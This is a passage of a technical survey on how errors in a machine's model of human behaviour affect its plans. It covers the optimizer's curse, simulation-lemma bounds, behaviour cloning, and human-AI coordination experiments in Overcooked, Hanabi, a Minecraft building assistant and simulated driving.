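Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed on average, even if no single estimate is biased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat V_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

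$$\hat V_c - V_c \;\ge\; \hat V_c - V_b \;\ge\; \hat V_b - V_b$$

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the disappointment on the left is at least zero on average.

The expected disappointment depends on the number of options and how far apart their true values are. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, it is 85% of the standard deviation of an estimate. With ten options it is 154%. It shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected figures in that paper that came from a faulty simulation. When neighbouring options among the three are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 54% of a standard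 deviation, not 22% as first reported, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 21% and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

A planner is especially prone to this because it compares many policies and takes a maximum in every state on every sweep. Murphy gives an example in which an agent can stop and get 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if there are ten actions and the agent has tried each one once, the highest reward it has seen will be about 1.4 on average, so it will usually move. The inflated value then enters the calculation for every state that leads there. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) warns that bias that spreads this way can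 make even a clearly bad action look optimal.

All the plans are evaluated with the same human model, so if it overestimates how often people give way, it inflates the value of every plan that relies on their doing so. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors make the disappointment smaller. This helps little when the plans rely on the person to different degrees. At the doorway, the value of going depends heavily on $p$, while the value of waiting does not depend on it at all.

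The theorem also assumes unbiased estimates, but a misspecified human model may itself be biased in either direction. If it underestimates people enough, the plan may do better than predicted. Selection still favours the plans whose estimated values are highest relative to their true values.

An inflated promise does not always mean a bad choice. *Information-Theoretic Methods* points out that the choice suffers most when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise in their estimates. If the gap is much larger, the agent rarely picks the wrong action, and if it is much smaller, picking the wrong one costs little. The doorway with 20 recorded encounters follows this pattern:

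| True $p$ | Chance that the robot wrongly goes | Loss if it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05% | 5.87 | 0.003 |
| 0.85 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.91 | 45% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

At $p = 0.85$, the estimated value of going has a standard deviation of about 1.2, close to the gap of 0.91. The bad case in the first table, where the modeled probability is 95% and the true one is 60%, would hardly ever arise from 20 fair observations. Such an error would require a misspecified model or records that do not represent the person the robot now meets.

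Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A robot that has met many people at many doorways could reasonably estimate them from those encounters, but a new kind of machine has no such history.

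### From an error in the human policy to an error in the MDP

The doorway is small enough to check every case. For larger problems, one would like a general limit on what a wrong human model can cost. The first step is to measure the error. Take the difference between the real and modelled probability of each human action, ignore the signs, and add them up. This is the L1 distance. Let $e$ be its largest value in any state:

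$$e = \max_s \sum_h \left| \pi_H(h \mid s) - \hat\pi_H(h \mid s) \right|$$

When the person has two actions, $e$ is twice the error in either action's probability. For example, if the model gives an action a probability of 95% and the true probability is 90%, then $e = 0.1$. The largest possible value of $e$ is 2.

Suppose that the machine knows the rules of the task, so that only the human model is wrong. Write $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the induced transition probabilities that the model gives in place of the true $\bar P(s' \mid s,a)$. Then

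$$\sum_{s'} \left| \bar P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \right| \;\le\; \sum_h \left| \pi_H(h \mid s) - \hat\pi_H(h \mid s) \right| \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,h) \;\le\; e$$

The inner sum over $s'$ equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of all possible next states. An error of $e$ in the human policy therefore causes an error of at most $e$ in the transitions. The transition error can be much smaller, because confusing two human actions doesn't affect the transitions if both lead to the same next state.

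Now scale the rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1. The difference between the real and modelled average reward is

$$\left| \sum_h \big( \pi_H(h \mid s) - \hat\pi_H(h \mid s) \big)\, r(s,a,h) \right|$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and subtracting $\tfrac12$ from every reward doesn't change the error in the average reward. After the subtraction, every reward is within $\tfrac12$ of zero, so the error is at most $e/2$. If the reward depends only on the state and the machine's own action, the error is zero.

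Theorists use similar arguments for games in which players learn from records of experts. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) holds one player's policy fixed and bounds the change in value by the distance between the other player's policy and its estimate. If the machine also has to learn the rules of the task, there is a second source of error. *CyberWorld* (2026), a study of automated defence against cyberattacks, adds a term for errors about mechanics to a term for errors about strategy.

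### The simulation lemma

The next step is to turn errors in transitions and rewards into an error in value. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest L1 error in the transition probabilities and $\epsilon_R$ the largest error in the rewards. Run the same policy $\pi$ in the real process and in the modelled one. The simulation lemma limits the difference between the two values:

$$\left| V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) \right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

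Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh (2002) and stress the square in the second term. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, so for the same model errors, looking ten times as far ahead multiplies the transition-error term in the bound by about a hundred and the reward-error term by only ten.

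The two processes start together and then diverge. An L1 error of $\epsilon_T$ means that the two distributions over next states disagree about at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability, because any excess in some states is matched by a shortfall in others and the L1 error counts both. The original lemma in effect adds $\epsilon_T/2$ of disagreement at every step, so the disagreement after $t$ steps is $t\,\epsilon_T/2$. In the worst case, the reward is 1 in one process and 0 in the other wherever they disagree. Summing the discounted differences in expected reward over all steps gives the second term.

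With $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, however, the disagreement would reach 100% after 20 steps and 200% after 40, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two processes' state distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of it. With $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, at least 95% remains after one step, 60% after ten and 0.6% after a hundred. The overlap never falls below zero, so the disagreement never exceeds 100%.

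At step $t$, then, the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. Inside it the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$, and outside it by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences and simplifying gives the tight version of the lemma:

$$\left| V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) \right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R + \dfrac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma) + \tfrac12\gamma\,\epsilon_T}$$

The original lemma has the same numerator, divided by $1-\gamma$ alone, so the two versions nearly agree for very small errors. Lobel and Parr show that the original is the linear approximation to the tight version near zero error. The two differ noticeably once $\epsilon_T$ is no longer small compared with $1-\gamma$, which happens at a smaller error when the machine plans further ahead.

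### What the chosen plan can lose

The lemma compares one policy in two processes, but a designer wants to compare two policies with the same real person. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the real person and $\hat\pi$ the planner's choice. The loss splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

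The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the model. The other two parts are each the error in the value of a single policy, so the lemma applies to both, and the loss is at most twice the lemma's bound. The factor of two comes from adding the two errors, since the model's value for the best plan may be too low by the full bound while its value for $\hat\pi$ is too high by the same amount.

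At the doorway, with a modelled probability of 95% and a true probability of 60%, the best plan is to wait. The model values waiting correctly, so the first part is 0. The middle part is 9 − 9.42 = −0.42 and the last is 9.42 − 3.13 = 6.29, which add up to the loss of 5.87. Only one of the two errors is present, and the middle part slightly reduces the loss it causes.

The next table gives the bounds for $e = 0.1$ when the rewards are exact.

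| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound, one policy | Tight bound, one policy | Tight bound doubled, for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 | 166 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the plan is guaranteed to lose no more than 6.2 out of 10, which is weak but informative. At 0.99, the original bound is almost five times the highest possible value, which is 100. The tight bound for a single policy stays below 100, but the bound on the plan's loss is twice as large, at 166, and no plan could lose more than 100. A human model that is off by five percentage points in a two-way choice is good by most standards, yet these bounds guarantee nothing for a machine that looks a hundred steps ahead with it. If the rewards also depend on what the person does, the bounds are slightly worse. For example, the tight bound for a single policy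 at 0.9 rises from 3.1 to 3.4.

The doubled tight bound guarantees a loss of no more than a tenth of the highest possible value only if the model's error $e$ is at most about 0.012 at a discount factor of 0.9, or about 0.001 at 0.99. If a person gives way 70% of the time, reducing the standard error of that one probability to the required level takes about 6,000 encounters at 0.9 and about 740,000 at 0.99, and the robot would need as many in every other state. Nobody will collect that much data on one person at a doorway, so in practice any assurance about long plans must come from somewhere other than this bound.

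### How far to trust the bound

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight, meaning that no smaller one holds in every case. Their example can be adapted to a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as its human partner stays. The real partner never leaves, but under the model the partner has a 5% chance of leaving for good at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 10 and the value under the model is 6.9. The difference of 3.1 equals the bound.

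However, this robot has no decisions to make, so its wrong model does not reduce its reward. The proof of tightness concerns one policy in two processes, so it does not show that a plan can lose twice the bound. The loss can still be large when the robot has to choose between two partners. Suppose the model gives both a 5% chance of leaving at each step, while in reality one never leaves and the other leaves 10% of the time. Then $e$ is 0.1 for both partners. They look equally good under the model, and a planner that picks the one who leaves gets 5.3 instead of 10. So for these settings, the worst possible loss is between 4.7 and 6.2.

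A worst-case bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. Rescaling the doorway's rewards from the range −10 to 10 to the range 0 to 1 allows a comparison of the two. When the model's probability is 90% and the true one is 93%, the doubled tight bound is about 94 in the doorway's original units, and the actual loss is 0.18. When the model's probability is 70% and the true one is 30%, the bound is 348 and the loss is zero. The bound covers the case where every unexpected action by the person does as much damage as possible, and it does not depend on how much better the best plan is than the alternatives.

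The guarantee also assumes that the machine knows the reward. An assistant may instead have to infer what the person wants, using the same human model that it uses to predict actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that the error in the inferred reward can then be arbitrarily large compared with the error in the human model, although under some assumptions it should be small on average. A small $e$ therefore limits the damage from bad predictions but not, in the worst case, the damage from pursuing the wrong goal.

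In practice, $e$ is difficult to use because it is the largest error in any state, including states where nobody has ever observed the person. Luo and colleagues describe a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the recorded data instead, but adds a term that grows as the new plan departs from the behaviour that produced the records. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, prove a bound that counts transition errors only along the two paths that the planner's policy and the truly best policy take through the model.

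This can make the bound much smaller, since a robot that never enters the kitchen can be entirely wrong about how people behave there without increasing the bound. It also means that a good average score on recorded behaviour offers little protection if the model's errors are concentrated in the states the plan visits. Dann and colleagues give the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a planner can learn to visit repeatedly.

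## Planning with an imitated human: experiments in games

How much a wrong human model worsens a plan depends on where the model errs and which states the plan visits, so researchers have to measure the effect. They have mostly used cooperative games, where a simulated person can play thousands of rounds and real people are easy to record. They usually train the simulated person by behaviour cloning.

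### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is a black-box way to model a person. The modeller stores each recorded moment as a pair $(s_i, h_i)$, the state and the action the person took in it, and fits a predictor, usually a neural network, by maximum likelihood. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_H(h_i \mid s_i)$$

and then checking the predictions on records that the network has not seen.

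A cross-entropy of 0 means the model gave every recorded action a probability of 100%. If it gave each of them 50%, the cross-entropy would be 0.69. The method treats the pairs as unrelated examples, although each state in a recording results partly from the person's earlier actions.

### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a clone acting in the person's place breaks a standard assumption of prediction theory, that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The clone's actions affect which states it meets next, so one mistake can take it to a state the person never visited, where it has no data to guide it.

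*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation of the damage. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of a task with $T$ steps, and that after its first error it is completely lost. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore

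$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min(T,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

With an error rate of 1%, the clone loses about half a step in a task of 10 steps and about 37 steps in a task of 100. If every mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a clone has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, the clone's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. In some problems the extra cost does grow as $T^2$, but it grows more slowly when mistakes are easy to repair. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $\epsilon$ is instead measured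 in the states that the clone itself visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. To lower the error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the clone, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains the clone.

Later theory gives cloning better guarantees under some conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that when the expert is deterministic and follows one rule throughout, a clone trained on cross-entropy needs a number of recordings that grows only linearly with the length of the task. For experts who randomise, they prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition similar to easy repair removes it. These results assume that the model family contains the expert's policy, which may not be true for people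 at a doorway or in a kitchen, who also don't act deterministically.

The discussion so far concerns a clone that replaces the expert while everything else stays the same. Planning with a clone adds another source of distribution shift, because the records show people working with other people, not with a machine. Two people rarely face each other at a doorway for ten seconds, but a robot that always waits could cause this whenever it meets someone hesitant. The clone's error rate on the original records does not limit its error with a machine partner, even on the first step, so the $T^2\epsilon$ bound does not carry over. The optimizer's curse also applies, and Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a clone's errors.

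### The Overcooked experiment

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a clone is nevertheless good enough to plan with. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

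The experiments use a cooperative game because a wrong model of the other player does more harm there than in a competitive one. An opponent's unexpected mistake benefits the planner, which in a small example expects 3 points and gets 7. When both players share a payoff, a planner that relies on its partner to help reach an outcome worth 8 gets only 1 if the partner makes the wrong move.

The study used five kitchens and recorded pairs of online workers playing in each:

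| Layout | Main difficulty | Recordings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get round a ring without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | 15 |

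Each recording lasted about 1,200 steps. The researchers discarded pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, so the remaining players were fairly competent.

For each layout, the researchers split the recordings at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. The planner could use one clone as its human model, while the other, the proxy human, stood in for the real person in the test. Each clone therefore learned from only six to nine recorded games. Because there was so little data, the researchers gave the networks 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck at times, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

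This split keeps the planner from training with the clone used to test it. But both clones have the same features, the same network design and the same source of players, so the test can't reveal a fault they share. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the human model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

They compared these agents:

- **Self-play:** an agent that learns by playing with a copy of itself.
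- **Population training:** one of three agents that learn by playing with each other, while altered copies of the best replace the worst.
- **Coupled planning:** a planner that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes one step and plans again after seeing what its partner did.
- **The clone**, used directly as a player.
- **Reinforcement learning with the human model:** an agent trained inside the induced MDP, with the clone choosing the partner's actions.
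- **A\* planning with the human model:** a search algorithm that looks for the quickest way to make soups, given the clone's predicted actions.

All the learning agents except the clone used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, the researchers also trained a PPO agent and ran an A\* planner, both with the proxy itself as the human model.

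The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled even to match the clone. The PPO agent trained with the clone did better than both and came closer to the yardstick agent. The yardstick agent was trained in the same way but with the proxy itself, so the remaining gap is the performance lost by training with the wrong model.

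The planner, rather than the model, caused some of the trouble. When PPO trained with a competent clone from the start, it often learned to let the clone do all the work. The researchers avoided this in four of the layouts by starting with self-play and gradually bringing in the clone. Even so, in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the trained agent left most of the work to its partner.

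### An exact planner with the wrong clone

The A\* experiment comes closest to the theory, because the planner is nearly optimal for whatever model it receives. The planner was so slow that Carroll and colleagues could run it on only two layouts. It scored far higher than coupled planning when it used the proxy as its human model, but did much worse when it used the other clone. A nearly optimal plan for one imitation of a human player was a poor plan for another, though both imitations came from the same pool of recordings.

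The size of that failure is hard to interpret. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made both the planner and the clones deterministic, so that a clone always took its most probable action. The game is also deterministic, so if the two cooks return to an earlier state, they repeat the same loop of moves until the game ends. Many runs ended in such loops and earned little or no reward. A single wrong prediction can start a loop, but a partner who sometimes acted at random would soon break it. The result shows that a wrong model can ruin an optimal plan, but the lost reward doesn't measure how wrong the model was.

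The scores are also coarse. The planning runs lasted 100 steps, and the researchers multiplied the results by four to compare them with the 400-step games, so each soup added 80 points to a run's score.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with an agent trained by self-play, population training or PPO with the human model. Everybody played all five layouts in the same order. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$). In pairwise comparisons, the agent trained with the human model earned more than those trained by self-play ($p=.01$) and population training ($p<.01$).

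Those figures exclude some sessions. Many participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, stopped cooking and got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. The researchers inspected the sessions by hand and removed these and the broken ones. They report removing 15 sessions with the population agent, 11 with self-play and 15 with the agent trained on the clone. When the uncooperative sessions were included, the advantage over population training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance ($p=.06$). The overall effect was also weaker. The paper reports it as $F(2,250)=4.10$, $p<.01$, but that statistic corresponds to a $p$ of about .018.

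Removing people who were not trying to play is reasonable, and the numbers removed were similar for all three agents. Still, people were excluded for how they behaved after meeting the agent, and an irritating agent may provoke more of them to misbehave. The advantage over population training is fairly secure, but the advantage over self-play depends on the exclusions.

The human model was weakest in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where two paired copies of a clone scored well below an average pair of people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agent gained little in these layouts because it had learned to expect the wrong behaviour. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where both the clone and the training were good, people paired with this agent outscored pairs of people.

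Across all the human games, the clones predicted people's actions much better than the self-play and population agents did, though less well than they predicted the proxy's actions. This fits the earlier point that a plan can work despite considerable model error. For instance, the self-play agent in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot and waited beside it while its human partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the clone used both pots. It could learn that people use both without accurate step-by-step predictions.

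The advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. The researchers guess that people adapted to the self-play agents' odd behavior, which the proxy could not do.

### A model of people, or just practice?

Carroll and colleagues raise an alternative explanation. A clone acts more randomly than a trained agent, so an agent that trains with a clone sees a wider range of states. Perhaps this wider practice helps the agent whether or not the clone resembles a person.

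They offer two replies. The first is that population training should also produce robust agents, yet it did no better than self-play. This is a weak test, because their population had only three members, all with the same network design. The second is that coupled planning also did badly with the proxy, even though a planner computes its move afresh in any state and so should be able to handle unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence, since the coupled planner seemed to fail largely because it planned for a partner that moves optimally, while the proxy was much slower. Loops may also have lowered its score. The planning results show only that the exact model helps, since the planner with the approximate model got stuck.

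In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the role of practice directly. They trained ten agents separately in self-play and paired them with each other. They then trained another ten that started their practice games from states taken from games between different agents. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so it could not learn the others' habits.

| Layout | With itself | With the others | With the others, after varied starts |
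|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The varied starts removed most of the performance drop in the three layouts where agents had done worse with a stranger. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mainly tests whether agents have seen enough states and is a poor benchmark for coordination with unfamiliar partners. They also tried the agents that the 2019 team had released, including the one trained with human data. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

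This weakens the case that the clone helped because it resembled people, but does not refute it. The unfamiliar partners in these tests were all PPO agents of one design. In Cramped Room, such agents lose almost nothing when paired with each other, yet in the 2019 study the self-play agents did worse there with real people than the agent trained with the clone. People probably create states that no trained agent creates. A clone supplies some of those states and also predicts what people do in them. Neither study has an arm that separates these two benefits. One way to separate them would be to train an agent with a partner as erratic as the clone but unlike a person.

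Agents trained with a variety of partners have since done well in the same kitchens. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), one such agent scored 149 with a proxy human in Coordination Ring. The two comparison agents, one of them a best response to a clone, scored 112 and 121. In Forced Coordination, the three had similar scores of 51, 48 and 44. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results with 40 real participants for an agent trained with varied, suboptimal partners. Despite the criticism of the old layouts, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still tests its agents on all five with human proxies.

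Varied practice is less useful when the players must communicate. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In the simplest kitchen, self-play agents averaged 154 with themselves and −55 with agents they had not trained with, because each pair had invented its own code, such as leaving a certain ingredient on a certain counter. Training from varied starts raised the score with unfamiliar agents only to −17. A machine joining people who already have a code would need to learn that code, and human data are an obvious source.

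### Hanabi and the amount of data

Hanabi is a card game built around such codes. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. A perfect team score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share a set of conventions. They released about 2% of the games and used the full collection to build proxy humans, which they keep on their own server. Anyone can train an agent on the released games and test it with the proxies.

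Plain clones would have made poor proxies. Even when trained on all the data, two-player clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of the games they played with themselves, and three-player clones in 66% to 76%. The researchers therefore improved the clones by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the clone's original behaviour. The resulting proxies scored zero in fewer than 1 game in 200. Their accuracy in predicting human moves was slightly lower than the clones', at 63% in the two-player game.

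The table shows average scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Released | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | Released | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to a clone | Released | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |

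In the two-player game, a clone trained on the released games is nearly useless as a player, yet the best response to such a clone scores 19.41. This is likely because a player has to get through the whole game without a third mistake, so its errors compound. A planner can learn the conventions from a clone that could not get through a game itself, and it can avoid the situations in which the clone plays badly. The three-player game has fewer recordings and worse clones, and there the best response scores lower than the improved clone.

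More data helped a great deal, particularly with three players. But the clone in the "All" row learned from the same games as the proxies, whereas Carroll and colleagues had kept training and test data separate, so its scores are best read as an upper limit for the method.

Off-belief learning, a method designed for unfamiliar partners, beat the best response in the two-player game without using any human games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not make good use of small human datasets. They have not yet tested the agents or the proxies with real people, so the ranking has been shown only for simulated players who follow one website's conventions.

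### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues used a game in which a person builds a house in a world based on Minecraft while an assistant tries to help without seeing the design. They compared eight models of the human before choosing one to plan with.

Two of the models were reward-seekers, trained by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. One of these, trained with PPO, approximates the Boltzmann model. Three were clones, trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. One clone was trained on the sessions where people built alone, one on those where an experienced player helped, and one on both. The clones had a memory of earlier steps, which improved their predictions and may have let a single model represent people of different skill.

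The last three combined each clone with planning, using a method called piKL. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) explains that planning is added because human records contain mistakes, which a clone also learns. piKL starts from the clone's probabilities and uses tree search, which simulates sequences of actions, to look for rewarding moves while staying close to those probabilities.

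The table compares four of the models with real people. The cross-entropy column is for people building alone, and the others give the share of the house finished.

| Builder | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeker (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
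| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models built much faster than humans and predicted individual actions badly. The clone predicted the next action best but built at about half the human pace for the first ten minutes, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The piKL model predicted single actions slightly less well than the clone but finished houses at nearly the human rate. That match is partly by design, because the researchers took the human pace into account when choosing how to balance reward against imitation.

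They trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-seekers the worst. So the model that best predicted the next action was not the best one to plan with. However, three of the eight simulated people in the test were piKL models, which may have favoured assistants trained with piKL models.

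The planning method mattered as much as the human model. The imitated human needed about 200 actions when building alone. The best assistant trained with PPO built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the human's actions to 158. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the hidden design and the human's next action from the history so far, then plans with tree search using those predictions. PPO had to learn to predict the design and act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

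Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with an expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

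The simulated builder was based on records of only five people, but the plan computed for it was useful to 16 others. These participants worked only with the assistant trained with the chosen piKL model, so all the evidence that this model is better for planning than a plain clone comes from simulated builders.

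## Why more data may not correct the model: experiments in simulated driving

In the cooking and card games, researchers fixed the human model before the planner used it. A robot that continues to work with people can keep recording them and refitting its model. The driving study by Swamy and colleagues shows that this may not correct a wrong model, because the robot's plan determines which human behaviour it records.

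### Two models of one driver

A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and another car is coming up behind in the middle or left lane. The robot can let this car pass and merge left behind it, or merge left in front of it, in which case the driver slows down to make room. Merging in front earns the robot more reward because the robot loses less time.

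The driver is a computer program that plans five steps ahead. Its reward has five parts: keeping away from other cars, staying in the middle of a lane, making progress, avoiding hard acceleration and sharp turns, and staying on the road.

Swamy and colleagues gave the robot either a neural network fitted to the driver's responses or a theory of mind, in which the driver maximises a reward with these same five parts but unknown weights $\theta$:

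$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H; \theta)$$

Here $u_R$ is the robot's plan for the next few steps, $u_H$ is the driver's, and $R_H$ is the driver's total reward over those steps. The robot estimates $\theta$ from recorded driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this one predicts a single best response. It also assumes the driver knows the robot's plan in advance, which is unrealistic. The simulated driver in the first experiment met all these assumptions exactly, so the theory of mind was tested under the best possible conditions.

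Both models began with records of the driver alone on the road, and at first they made very similar predictions. The robots still behaved differently, because the planner improves a plan by small changes and needs to know how the driver would respond to each change. By the chain rule, the effect of a change on the robot's reward $R_R$ is

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H}{\partial u_R}$$

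The last factor is the robot's influence on the driver. The network's data contained no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it estimated this influence as close to zero, and the robot using the network waited. The theory of mind includes a term for the driver's wish to avoid other cars, and this term kept some weight after the model was fitted to the early records. The model therefore predicted that the driver would slow down for a car moving in front, and the robot using this model merged before it had any data on how the driver reacts to other cars.

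### How the robot got stuck

The researchers then gave both models records of the driver reacting only mildly to a nearby car that held a constant speed. The theory of mind improved, since the same weight on avoiding collisions governs the response to a distant car and to a close one. The network did not improve, because it could not infer from a mild reaction the strong one that the merge requires.

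The obvious next step is to collect on-policy data, meaning records of the driver responding to the robot's own current policy. This is the standard answer to distribution shift, and DAgger rests on a similar idea. It failed here too:

1. The network predicts that the driver will carry on whatever the robot does.
2. The planner finds no room in front, so the robot lets the driver pass.
3. The new records show a driver passing a robot that waits.
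4. The network, retrained on these records, still predicts no room in front, so the plan stays the same.

A model in this position can predict its own data almost perfectly. Its mistake concerns a response that never appears in the data.

The network finally improved when Swamy and colleagues added data that a real robot could not collect for itself, because collecting it requires knowing the best plan beforehand. They computed that plan for the true simulated driver, recorded the driver's responses to it from various starting positions, and mixed these records with on-policy data. They say that the network then matched the theory of mind, though it needed about ten times as much data. In the caption to their results, however, they write that on average this robot still waited for the driver to pass. They suggest that records of people driving with each other might serve instead, wherever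 the robot's best plan resembles what people already do.

The robot can also learn a policy directly, without a human model. The researchers tried this with PPO, which used several orders of magnitude more data than the model-based robots but got less reward than the best of them. PPO had some disadvantages, since it had to learn how the cars move and could not plan as it drove.

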